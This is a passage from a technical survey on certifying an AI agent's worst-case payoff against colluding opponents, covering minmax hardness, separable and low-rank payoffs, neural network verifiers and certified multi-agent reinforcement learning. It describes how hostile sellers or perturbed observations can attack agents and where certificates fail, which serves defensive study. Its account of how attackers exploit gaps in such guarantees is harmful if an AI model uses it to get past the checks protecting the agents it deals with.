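| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, up to 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 29 seconds | Over 6 hours |

The coordinator method does well on large trees with little private information, and column generation does better on small trees with a lot of it. Real markets may have too much private information for the coordinator method. In Texas hold'em with two players on each side, a player can hold any of 1,326 pairs of cards, so k can reach 2,652. The pooled linear program does not depend on k, but full hold'em is far too large for it too.

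Both methods can provide a guarantee, but only against coalitions that cannot communicate during play. The coordinator method runs a regret-minimising learner for each side and averages their policies. The analyst can then compute the coalition's best response to the agent's average policy, and the agent's payoff against it is the certificate. If column generation stops early, its linear program contains only some of the coalition's plans, so its value may overstate the agent's worst-case payoff. The analyst then needs a proved bound on the coalition's best response over all plans.

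### Stochastic games against a team

If every player sees the current state of a stochastic game, the coalition has no private information to pool, so treating it as one player only gives its members shared random bits. Shapley showed in 1953 that two-player zero-sum stochastic games have a value when players discount later payoffs. An analyst can compute it by setting the estimate for every state to 0 and then repeatedly updating all the estimates. Each update solves the one-shot linear program for every state, with payoffs equal to the immediate payoff plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

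Since payoffs are never negative, the estimates approach the true values from below. Whenever the analyst stops, the agent's policy from the last set of linear programs guarantees a payoff of at least the final estimates. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before, 44 updates bring the error below 1% of the largest possible total payoff.

The linear programs still need a constraint for every joint action, so ten opponents with ten actions each require ten billion constraints per state. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) avoids this growth by extending the gradient method that Anagnostides and colleagues developed for one-shot games. The running time is polynomial in the number of states, the total number of actions (100 for these opponents), 1/ε and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

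However, the method finds only an approximate Nash equilibrium, so the payoff of the protected agent (which the paper calls the adversary) is not guaranteed. Several opponents might lower it much further by changing their policies together. For example, in the two-letter equilibrium where the buyer's payoff is 1, the sellers could cut it to 0 if both switched to avoiding the other platform.

An operator can still try to certify the agent's equilibrium policy. If that policy is fixed and everyone can see the state, finding the coalition's best joint response means solving a Markov decision process. The solution gives the payoff that the policy guarantees, though the calculation again has to include every joint action.

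## Payoff structures that remove the hardness, and when neural networks have them

The hardness results for the minmax value concern payoff tables in general, so a particular game may still be easy. The clique reduction relies on three features of its game. First, the agent's payoff depends on arbitrary combinations of the opponents' actions, because any two vertices may or may not be linked. Second, the agent has many actions, two for each label. Third, the opponents can choose any mixed strategies. An analyst who can show that a game lacks one of these features can sometimes compute its minmax value quickly. Knowing that a neural network produces the payoffs does not help by itself, because a small network can represent the clique game.

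### Payoffs that add up over opponents

Suppose the buyer in the two-letter game needs two different components, one from each seller, and must order both on the same platform. Each seller again withdraws its stock from A or B, but now the buyer gets 1/2 for each component it receives.

| Protected agent | Sellers: A, A | Sellers: A, B | Sellers: B, A | Sellers: B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
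| B | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The buyer can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a coin. The sellers can hold the buyer to 1/2 without randomizing if one avoids A and the other avoids B. The minmax value therefore equals the security value, whereas in the original game they differed by 1/4.

The difference is that the buyer's payoff is now *separable*, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve only one opponent:

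u₁(a₁, a₂, …, aₗ) = f₂(a₁, a₂) + … + fₗ(a₁, aₗ).

If every player's payoff is a sum of pairwise terms like these, researchers call the game polymatrix, as in *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games* (2025). For a guarantee, only the protected agent's payoff needs this form.

The security value and the minmax value are equal for every separable payoff. Suppose each opponent draws its actions independently, with the same frequencies as in a coordinated coalition's best plan. The expected value of each fⱼ stays the same, because it depends only on the agent's action and opponent j's own probabilities. Each of the agent's actions therefore earns what it earned against the coordinated plan. So independent opponents can hold the agent to its security value, and the minmax value is never lower than that.

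The linear program also shrinks. With pairwise payoffs, as MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, point out, the opponents can minimise a player's payoff without coordinating. The program therefore needs only one guaranteed amount vⱼ for each opponent:

maximise v₂ + … + vₗ

subject to Σ x(a₁) · fⱼ(a₁, aⱼ) ≥ vⱼ for every opponent j and every action aⱼ,

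Σ x(a₁) = 1, and x(a₁) ≥ 0 for every a₁.

Against nine sellers with ten actions each, this program has 90 constraints instead of a billion.

The operator should solve this program rather than settle for a Nash equilibrium, because the agent's equilibrium strategy may guarantee less than its equilibrium payoff. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) explains that a different linear program finds an equilibrium when all payoffs are pairwise and sum to zero. In MacQueen and Wright's game Offense-Defense, the agent can relax or defend, and each of two opponents can attack the agent or the other opponent. The agent always gets 0 if it defends, and loses 1 for every opponent that attacks it if it relaxes. If the agent relaxes while the opponents attack each other, nobody gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium in which the agent gets 0. But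 if both opponents attack the agent instead, it loses 2.

Pairwise terms don't remove the hardness if some of them involve two opponents. Suppose each of two opponents names a vertex in a network of n vertices. The agent gets 1 if they name the same vertex or two unlinked vertices, whatever it does. It also bets on a vertex and an opponent, winning n if that opponent names the vertex and losing n if the other one does. If the opponents choose vertices with different probabilities, some bet gains the agent at least as much as the difference could reduce its payoff, so they do no worse by using the same probabilities. Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 that two independent draws from one distribution give the same vertex or an unlinked pair with probability at least 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest clique. Drawing uniformly from that clique achieves this minimum. The minmax value is therefore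 1/ω before rescaling, and finding ω is NP-hard. The CLS-completeness result of Anagnostides and colleagues for equilibria also holds when all payoffs are pairwise.

### Testing for separability

An analyst can test a payoff for separability by fixing the agent's action and choosing two actions for each of two opponents. This gives a two-by-two table of the agent's payoffs, and in a separable game the sums along its two diagonals are equal. MacQueen and Wright's card game Bad Card fails this test. A player who calls with a bad card loses β if either of the others calls and wins β if both fold, so the diagonal sums are 0 and −2β.

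Real payoffs will rarely be exactly separable. If some separable table is within δ of the true one in every entry, the minmax value exceeds the security value by at most 2δ, because replacing the true table with the separable one changes each value by at most δ. If two diagonal sums differ by D, then δ is at least D/4. In the original two-letter game, the sums are 1 and 2, so δ is at least 1/4, and there is a separable table within 1/4 of the true one. The bound on the gap between the two values is then 1/2, twice the actual gap.

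Random tests of this kind can't prove that a payoff is separable, only that it isn't, because one untested combination may break the pattern. With a full table of payoffs, a linear program can find the smallest δ.

### Interactions of low rank

The opponents' actions may interact in a simple way. Suppose the first seller has 10,000 possible offers, each with a quality score between 0 and 1, and the buyer's payoff is this score multiplied by a number that depends on the buyer's action and the second seller's offer. The first seller's mix of offers then affects the buyer's expected payoff only through its average score. For example, always making an offer that scores 0.5 has the same effect as mixing equally between offers that score 0 and 1.

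More generally, the interaction has *rank* r if r is the smallest number of products needed to write the payoff as

u₁(a₁, a₂, a₃) = h₁(a₂) · g₁(a₁, a₃) + … + hᵣ(a₂) · gᵣ(a₁, a₃).

The first opponent's mixed strategy then matters only through r averages, one for each function h. *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2007) defines rank similarly for any number of players, though it uses "separable" more broadly, for any game whose payoffs are sums of products. It also shows that a player whose strategy matters only through r averages never needs to mix more than r + 1 actions. The first seller could therefore replace any mixture of its 10,000 offers with a mixture of two.

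Stein and colleagues use this to compute approximate equilibria of two-player games, but note that their method doesn't extend to more players because the conditions stop being linear. For the minmax value of a three-player game, the analyst can restore linearity by fixing the first opponent's averages, as Hansen and colleagues do by fixing the probabilities of an opponent with few actions. The search has three steps:

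1. Divide the possible values of the r averages into small cells.
2. Use a linear program to discard every cell that no mixed strategy of the first opponent can reach.
3. For each remaining cell, set the averages to the cell's centre and solve a linear program for the second opponent's best strategy.

Suppose every h lies between 0 and 1 and every g between −1 and 1. If the cells have width 2ε/r, every average is within ε/r of its cell's centre, so replacing the averages with the centres changes the agent's expected payoff by at most ε. The lowest answer over all cells is therefore within ε of the minmax value.

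| Rank | Cells for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 3.4 million |
| 5 | 980 billion |

The number of cells doesn't depend on how many actions the opponents have. For a fixed rank, it stays polynomial even if the error must shrink like 1/n, so low rank avoids the NP-hardness result too. The clique game does not have low rank, because its payoffs contain the network's table of links, whose rank is usually close to the number of vertices. At rank 100, the search would need about 10³⁷⁰ cells.

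A similar compression can make the security value computable when the payoff table is too large to write down. In the Colonel Blotto game, two players divide their troops among several battlefields, and the number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the number of battlefields. *From Duels to Battlefields* (2016) solves the game by rewriting it as one of polynomial size whose payoff is bilinear (linear in each player's strategy when the other's is fixed). This works because each battlefield contributes separately to the payoff, so the analyst needs only the probability of each troop count on each battlefield.

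### Few actions and identical opponents

If the agent has few actions, the analyst can go through small sets of opponents' actions, though the computation required rises steeply with each action the agent adds. Having few actions per opponent helps most when the opponents are also interchangeable, so that the agent's payoff depends only on how many of them choose each action. With 100 sellers and three actions each, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ joint actions but only 5,151 possible counts. The linear program for the security value needs one constraint per count, so it is easy to solve.

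This symmetry also makes payoffs easier to learn. *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025) describes how Sokota and colleagues trained a neural network on symmetric games to predict a player's payoff from deviating from a strategy that all the others use.

The minmax value takes more work to compute, because interchangeable opponents may still do best with different strategies, as in "odd man in". *Discretized Multinomial Distributions and Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2008) finds approximate equilibria by rounding every probability to a grid and searching all combinations, and the same method works for the minmax value. Suppose ten sellers have two actions each. Rounding all ten sellers' probabilities to multiples of 0.02 changes the buyer's expected payoff by at most 0.1. There are about 10¹⁷ ways to assign the 51 grid values to the sellers,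 but only 75 billion if it doesn't matter which seller gets which value. If the sellers are copies of one model and must all use the same probability, there are only 51 possibilities.

Knowing that the opponents are identical copies does not remove the hardness when they have many actions. If the network in the clique game contains a k-clique, both opponents can use the same optimal strategy, so an analyst still has to find out whether the clique exists.

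### A small network that computes the clique game

An analyst can't assume that games between neural networks avoid these worst cases just because the networks are compact and smooth enough to train. The clique game is a counterexample, because a network built from *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, can compute its payoffs exactly.

Take the clique game with ten labels and 100 vertices. The network receives the players' actions as zeros and ones, with one input for each of the agent's 20 guesses and one for each label and vertex that an opponent can name. To check whether two inputs are both 1, a unit adds them and subtracts 1. The first layer computes four quantities, each equal to 0 or 1:

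- L is 1 if the opponents' labels match. It is the sum of ten units, one for each label.
- S is 1 if their vertices match, which takes 100 units.
- E is 1 if their vertices have a link. For each vertex, one unit adds the first opponent's input for that vertex to the second opponent's inputs for all its neighbours and subtracts 1. This takes another 100 units.
- G is 1 if the agent's guess is correct, which takes 20 units.

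The agent gets 0 only if its guess is wrong and the opponents' answers don't clash. Their answers avoid a clash if both labels and vertices match, or if the labels differ and the vertices have a link. Two units in the second layer cover these cases:

payoff = 1 − max(0, L + S − 1 − G) − max(0, E − L − G).

The network has 232 hidden units and about 56,000 weights, while the payoff table has 20 million entries. A fast method for computing minmax values from the weights of such networks would therefore also find cliques. Knowing only that the payoffs come from a ReLU network does not make the problem easier.

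Equilibria are hard to find even when the payoff is a quadratic polynomial, which is simpler than most neural networks. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* proves that finding one is PPAD-complete in games between teams with such payoffs.

Unrestricted networks also learn non-separable interactions in practice. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) tests methods that learn a joint payoff for two cooperating agents with three actions each. In one game, both agents get 12 if they both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. The unrestricted network recovered this table, but QMIX, a method in which the joint payoff can only rise with each agent's individual score, did not. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) found that QMIX also failed on a similar table. A separable model would do badly too, since by the diagonal test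 it must be wrong by at least 9 somewhere in the table, where payoffs range from −12 to 12.

A designer can build structure into a payoff network. For example, *Learning Parametric Monotone Games* (2026) makes its networks convex in chosen inputs by keeping certain weights nonnegative. Such structure may make the model easy to analyse, but the operator must subtract the model's largest error from any guarantee computed with it before that guarantee applies to the real game.

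### Opponents with limited policies

The clique reduction also assumes that the opponents can choose any mixed strategy, which may not be true of real networks. Certification is easiest when the opponents' policies are fixed and known. If each of two sellers runs one of 1,000 saved versions of its agent, an analyst can evaluate the buyer's strategy against all million pairs and certify the lowest expected payoff. The certificate stays valid if the sellers switch between saved versions at random, because the buyer's expected payoff is then a weighted average of the million results. It no longer applies once a seller retrains its agent.

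A proved limit on what the opponents' networks can do may also be enough. Suppose the output layer of each seller's agent in the two-letter game makes it avoid platform A with probability at least 0.7, whatever its other weights are. If the sellers randomize independently, they both avoid B at most 9% of the time, so a buyer that always orders on B is guaranteed 0.91. If the sellers share random bits, they can both avoid B up to 30% of the time, and the guarantee falls to 0.7. Both figures are well above the game's security value of 1/2.

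Limiting the size of the opponents' networks is less useful. In the clique game, each opponent can carry out the best attack by storing a list of ten vertices and picking one at random. A small network can do that, even though finding the list may be very hard.

### The limited-capacity minimax theorem

A game between two neural networks may not have a value. Each side chooses its network's weights, and the payoff is generally neither convex nor concave in those weights, so von Neumann's minimax theorem doesn't apply directly and it may matter who commits first. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) shows that a weaker form of the theorem still holds.

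In their setting, a network can play a mixed strategy by turning a random number into an action. The expected payoff is complicated as a function of the weights but bilinear in the two distributions over actions that the networks produce. The proof has three steps:

1. If each side may mix several networks of a given size, the ordinary minimax theorem applies and the game has a value.
2. A limited number of networks is enough to approximate the best mixture. For an error of ε, this number grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε² and to the number of parameters in each network.
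3. One larger ReLU network can imitate the mixture. To imitate ten smaller networks, for example, it can use the first decimal digit of its random number to choose one of them and the remaining digits as that network's input.

It follows that two networks with p parameters each can nearly form an equilibrium, provided that challengers are much smaller. For an error of ε, the guarantee covers challengers with up to about ε√p parameters, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. For a network with a million parameters and an error of 0.01, that is about ten parameters. The theorem helps explain why training a single pair of networks can work, but it gives little assurance against an attacker whose network is as large as the agent's.

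The theorem also assumes bounded weights and, for networks that produce distributions, a single random number as input. Gidel and colleagues tested networks with 16 random inputs, more than the theorem allows, on a continuous version of Colonel Blotto with three battlefields. As training went on, the best responses they found by gradient ascent gained less and less against the trained agent, but stronger responses may exist that gradient ascent didn't find.

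The theorem's main limitation for an agent facing a coalition is that it has only two players. If one network with one random input controls all the opponents, they form a coordinated coalition and the theorem concerns the security value. If the opponents are separate networks with separate random inputs, the first step of the proof fails, because mixing over pairs of networks would give the opponents shared randomness.

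### Hidden convexity

Gidel and colleagues proved that good networks exist, but their theorem doesn't give a way to find them. Researchers have studied when training succeeds in *hidden convex-concave games*, where the payoff is convex in one network's outputs and concave in the other's, but neither convex nor concave in the weights.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that alternating gradient steps by the two players lead to an equilibrium with high probability if each player is a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The proof requires that small changes to the weights can move a network's outputs in every direction. Otherwise, some strategies are out of reach and training may stall at a point that is not an equilibrium. A wide network with suitable random starting weights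 has this property at the start, and the proof shows that training does not move the weights far enough to lose it.

The required width grows as n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d the number of inputs. For 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each, that is about ten million hidden units, ignoring constant factors. The theorem also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and a payoff that is strongly convex in one player's outputs and strongly concave in the other's. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis consider the architecture the main gap between their theorem and practice, where networks are usually deep. They leave games with more than two players to future work.

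Several independent opponents are a problem even without neural networks, because the agent's best-response payoff is not convex in their probabilities. If both sellers in the two-letter game avoid A with probability p, the buyer's best payoff is 1 at p = 0 and 3/4 at p = 1/2. If the payoff were convex, it would be at most 0.875 at the midpoint, p = 1/4, but it is about 0.94.

Hidden monotonicity is a version of hidden convexity for several players. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) cites a 2021 result that it guarantees convergence to a solution in non-convex games with many players. But when the opponents share a goal and the hidden variables are their mixed strategies, it requires the agent's expected payoff to be convex in all the opponents' probabilities together. A product pq of two opponents' probabilities is not convex, since it curves upwards along p = q and downwards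 along p + q = 1. The condition therefore excludes all such products, which are the interactions that make the minmax value hard to compute, and allows only separable payoffs.

Adding a penalty can make the payoff convex again, but it changes the game. A penalty of (p² + q²)/2 makes pq convex, but it is at least as large as pq itself, so a guarantee for the penalised game may be far from the true worst-case payoff in the original.

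### What measurements exist

Nobody appears to have published measurements of a learned payoff network's rank, or of how separable it is in several opponents' actions. The closest evidence on separability comes from MacQueen and Wright, who studied small games with known payoffs. They used 900 runs of self-play to train strategies for three-player Leduc poker, a simplified poker with eight cards. They then looked for pairwise payoffs that matched the game's payoffs when these strategies played one another. The largest error averaged 0.009 in the game's payoff units.

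This explains why self-play does well in that game, but it isn't a worst-case bound, because the match holds near the strategies that self-play produces and a hostile coalition can play very differently. In a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, where players must agree on the meaning of signals, the error was 0.5 on payoffs of 0 and 1, the same as from always predicting 0.5.

The evidence on rank is less direct, because it comes from tables of how one agent's value depends on its own state and action, with no opponents involved. *Harnessing Structures for Value-Based Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sampled tables of 32 states and 18 actions from networks trained on Atari games and found that many had low approximate rank. *Uncertainty-aware Low-Rank Q-Matrix Estimation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports ranks of about two to three times the number of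 action dimensions in simulated robot control.

*Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) comes closer, because its method learns a payoff table for each pair of cooperating agents. In a predator-prey task with six actions per agent, the agents learned faster when the tables were limited to ranks of 1 to 4 than when they were unrestricted. In a second task, even rank 1 did slightly better than no restriction. This suggests that low rank was enough to learn those tasks, but it does not show that the true payoffs had low rank, or that the error was small for every pair of actions, which a certificate would require.

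### Whether hardness protects the agent

An operator should not rely on the worst attack being hard to compute. The coalition may not find it either, so an agent in a hard game might be safer than its minmax value suggests. This is true to some extent in the repeated games of Borgs and colleagues, where players have to find a punishment before they can threaten to use it.

The coalition can often avoid the hard problem. Against a fixed mixed strategy in an explicit one-shot game, it only needs to find the column of the payoff table that is worst for the agent. With two sellers who have 1,000 actions each, that means checking a million columns. If its members share random bits, a linear program finds their best plan.

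NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so even independent opponents may find the problem easy. For example, improving one opponent's strategy at a time worked almost as well as the best solver on the random three-player games of Basilico and colleagues. Attackers can also settle for less than the best attack, such as a clique of nine vertices in the clique game with ten labels.

Attackers may also have months to search before the first order, and an attack that works against one copy of the agent works against every other copy in the same game. The operator has to rule out every attack because the attackers need only one. New algorithms can also weaken any protection that depends on hardness.

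Cryptography also depends on hard problems, but users draw their keys at random from families that have resisted attack for years. Nobody chooses the payoffs of a market this way, and the coalition may even have helped to design them. Suppose the sellers write the compatibility rules for a million products and plant a clique of 100 products among otherwise random links. In a clique game with 100 labels, they can hold the buyer's payoff to 0.01 without searching, because they already know the clique. A reviewer might estimate the worst case by building a clique greedily, adding any product compatible with all those chosen so far. This search would typically get stuck at about 20 products, which holds the buyer's payoff only to 0.05, so the reviewer would overstate the worst-case payoff by a factor of five.

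## Bounding the worst case of a neural policy by verification

A payoff table or game tree is impossible to write down for an agent that reads prices, messages or camera images, because it has far too many possible inputs. A neural network turns each input into an action, and sometimes a second network predicts the payoff. An operator can still ask for a guarantee of the form

f(x) ≥ v for every x in X,

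where x is everything the coalition sends to the agent, X is the set of inputs the coalition can produce, and f(x) is the agent's expected payoff when it responds to x. A *neural network verifier* is a program that tries either to prove such a statement or to find an input that violates it.

The analyst builds f by joining the policy network to a formula or network for the payoff. If X contains every joint input, a proof also covers sellers who share random bits. If the sellers have private information, including every joint input treats them as if they pooled it, which can make the bound too pessimistic.

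### Why exact verification is hard

For a fixed pattern of active neurons in a ReLU network, meaning those whose input is positive, f is a linear function of the coalition's input, and a linear program can find its lowest value. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this idea to show that the problem is in NP. A pattern whose lowest value is below v is a short proof that the guarantee fails. But 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a proof that the guarantee holds has to rule out a value below v for every one of them.

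A reduction from 3-SAT shows that the problem is also NP-hard. Each variable of the formula becomes an input between 0 and 1 that the coalition controls. For a condition such as "p or q or not r", one neuron computes max(0, 1 − p − q − (1 − r)). When the inputs are 0 or 1, the neuron outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds.

The coalition could make all these neurons output 0 by setting every input to 1/2, so the network needs a penalty for inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Two more neurons per variable compute max(0, p) and max(0, 2p − 1). The penalty is the first minus the second, which equals p up to 1/2 and 1 − p above it, so it is 0 only when p is 0 or 1. The network multiplies this penalty by the number of conditions that contain the variable.

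Let the payoff be the sum of the failures and penalties. If the formula has a solution, the coalition can enter it and hold the payoff to 0. If not, the payoff is at least 1 for every input, because rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never raises the payoff, and some condition fails after rounding. According to *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), the first published proofs of NP-completeness were flawed at this step because some inputs between 0 and 1 passed as solutions without matching any true-or-false assignment.

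Computing the worst-case payoff is still hard even if we allow a constant error. With m conditions, the payoff above is at most 2.5m, so dividing by 2.5m puts it between 0 and 1. Håstad's theorem on 3-SAT then implies that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can distinguish a worst-case payoff of 0 from one of almost 0.05.

Restricting the network's shape may not make verification easier either. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for networks only four neurons wide, if they can have many layers. Rounding the weights can make verification harder. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that it is PSPACE-hard for networks that use low-precision numbers, when the property concerns individual bits.

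### Bounds from intervals, lines and cases

An *incomplete* verifier avoids the search through patterns by computing a lower bound on the lowest payoff. A bound of at least v proves the guarantee. If the bound is below v, the guarantee is unproved but may still be true.

Suppose two sellers send the buyer quotes x and y, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a network with four hidden neurons gives the buyer's payoff:

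a = max(0, x − y), b = max(0, y − x)

c = max(0, x + y − 1), d = max(0, 1 − x − y)

payoff = 1 − (a + b + c + d)/2.

*Interval bound propagation* computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. Both x − y and x + y − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The payoff is therefore at least 1 − 4/2 = −1. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it is computed as if all four neurons could output 1 at once, even though a and b can never both be positive.

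*Linear relaxation* tracks how each neuron depends on the quotes. If a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 1, its output is at most (z + 1)/2, the line that joins the ends of the ReLU curve. So a is at most (x − y + 1)/2 and b is at most (y − x + 1)/2. The quotes cancel when we add these bounds, which leaves a + b ≤ 1. Similarly, c + d ≤ 1, so the payoff is at least 0.

Branch-and-bound, the case-splitting method from the minmax solvers, removes the remaining error. If x ≥ y, then a is exactly x − y and b is 0. This split alone leaves the bound at 0, because the line still overestimates c and d. Splitting again on whether x + y ≥ 1 makes the payoff exactly linear in each case:

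| Case | Payoff | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ y and x + y ≥ 1 | 1.5 − x | 0.5 |
| x ≥ y and x + y ≤ 1 | 0.5 + y | 0.5 |
| x ≤ y and x + y ≥ 1 | 1.5 − y | 0.5 |
| x ≤ y and x + y ≤ 1 | 0.5 + x | 0.5 |

The guarantee is therefore 0.5, and the sellers can limit the buyer to that payoff by quoting x = 1. All three methods give higher values on a smaller input set. If a platform rejects quotes outside the range 0.4 to 0.6, intervals give 0.6, linear relaxation gives 0.8, and the true worst case is 0.9.

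For a neuron that raises the payoff, the verifier needs a line below the ReLU curve. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below it, so the verifier can adjust α to get the best final bound. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, does this with gradient ascent on a graphics processor (GPU). If the bound is still too low, it then splits neurons into cases. As before, the bound is valid even if the tool stops early.

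### What current verifiers can handle

Developers compare their verifiers each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The second-place verifier, which Claude Code wrote over two months, solved 3,108.

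One deliberately simple entry searched for a counterexample, then tried linear relaxation without splitting the problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's total, but only 544 proofs. This gives some idea of how much splitting matters, although part of the gap may be because the entry ran without a GPU.

The networks in the competition vary widely in size:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | What the verifier must prove |
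|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Safe advice throughout a region of flight states |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Same label throughout a box of sentence encodings |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same label if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to the whole image | Same label after a small change |

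The number of parameters alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. A proof about one altered pixel in a huge network can be easier than a proof about every possible input to a small one. A guarantee against a coalition is closer to the second case, because hostile sellers can submit any quote the platform accepts.

An operator should also not treat a verifier's answer alone as a certificate. The competition's results list one wrong or unsupported answer for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT, which still finished fourth. The competition doesn't yet require a proof that another program can check, though the organisers name this as a long-term goal. Many verifiers also model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step, so a guarantee with almost no margin may fail on real hardware.

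These tools are still far from able to verify language-model agents. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) had to verify the layers of GPT-2, a small model by current standards, one at a time because verifiers do not yet scale to the whole model. They propose joining the layers by proving that every output of one block lies inside the set of inputs already verified for the next. At layer 6, the input sets they could verify were still about five times too small for this.

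Results for single layers depend heavily on the method. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested 480 queries about attention heads, the parts of the model that relate words to one another, in the first layer of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. For perturbations of up to 0.005, its own method certified 85.4% of the queries, while intervals certified 8.5% and CROWN's linear relaxation certified 0.2%. Memory is also an obstacle, because standard implementations keep all the weights and relaxation coefficients on one processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) try to avoid this in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* by dividing them among several processors.

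Even a verifier that could handle the whole model would need a structured description of X, such as a grammar for valid offers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token messages. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try every one.

Sampling gives weaker assurance than verification. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. With the standard interval the paper starts from, if all 1,000 sampled answers are harmless, this probability is below about 0.53% with 99% confidence. But the sellers choose the prompt, and the bound does not cover any other message they could send.

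### Certified reinforcement learning

Most certificates for agents trained by reinforcement learning assume a weaker attacker who slightly alters what the agent observes. *Randomised smoothing* gives such certificates without analysing the network's internals. The agent makes many copies of an observation, adds random noise to each, and takes the action that the network picks most often. A slight change to the observation only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so an action that led by a clear margin is still picked most often.

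If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the favourite has probability at least p and the runner-up at most q, then no perturbation smaller than

σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can change the action. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the certified radius is about 0.128.

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) certifies a single agent's total reward instead of each action. The attacker can adapt to everything so far, but has a fixed noise budget for the whole run, measured as the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose a smoothed buyer earns at least 0.5 in 95% of runs without an attacker. If the attacker's budget is σ, the buyer still earns at least 0.5 in 74% of runs, so with no negative payoffs its expected payoff is at least 0.37. For a fixed budget, the guarantee doesn't weaken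 as runs get longer, but the attacker has less noise to use per step. Spread evenly, a budget of σ allows σ/10 per step over 100 steps and σ/100 over 10,000.

Another approach uses interval bounds while the agent is running. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, CARRL. For each action, CARRL computes the lowest value the network predicts over all observations close to the one received, then picks the action whose lowest value is highest. This bounds only the network's prediction of the payoff, which may be wrong.

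*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) gave the first certificates for teams of cooperating agents. The attacker can perturb every agent's observation at every step. The paper tests agents trained with VDN or QMIX on two small grid games, Checkers with two agents and Switch with four. The table shows the results for σ = 0.1, alongside the reward under an actual attack.

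| Game and method | Certified radius | Certified team reward | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, VDN | 0.031 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| Checkers, QMIX | 0.038 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
| Switch, VDN | 0.036 | 14 | 14.4 |
| Switch, QMIX | 0.038 | −20 | −20 |

The certified rewards almost match the rewards under attack, so the bounds are tight for this threat. But a policy with a tight certificate can still be poor, as in the last row.

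These certificates also depend on many statistical tests, one for each agent at each step. Four agents over 50 steps need 200 tests, and if each has a 1% chance of error, the expected number of errors is two. Mu and colleagues limit the expected share of false results among the tests that pass. A certificate for a whole run needs a stronger guarantee that limits the chance of even one error.

The threat model is a more serious problem for a buyer, because the agents in these games are all on the same side and the attacker can only make small changes to what they observe. A radius of 0.03 would cover a seller who slightly distorts the buyer's reading of a quote, but not a seller who withdraws stock.

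*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) comes closer to a coalition, because it allows some of the agents that send messages to lie. The receiving agent chooses an action based on each of many small random subsets of its messages, then combines the choices. If two of ten senders are hostile, 62% of all pairs of messages are entirely honest, so the honest pairs can outvote the rest when they agree. With subsets of three, the honest share falls to 47%, which is less than a majority. The defence needs mostly honest senders, so it cannot help a buyer whose only two sellers are both hostile.

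### Games with neural perception

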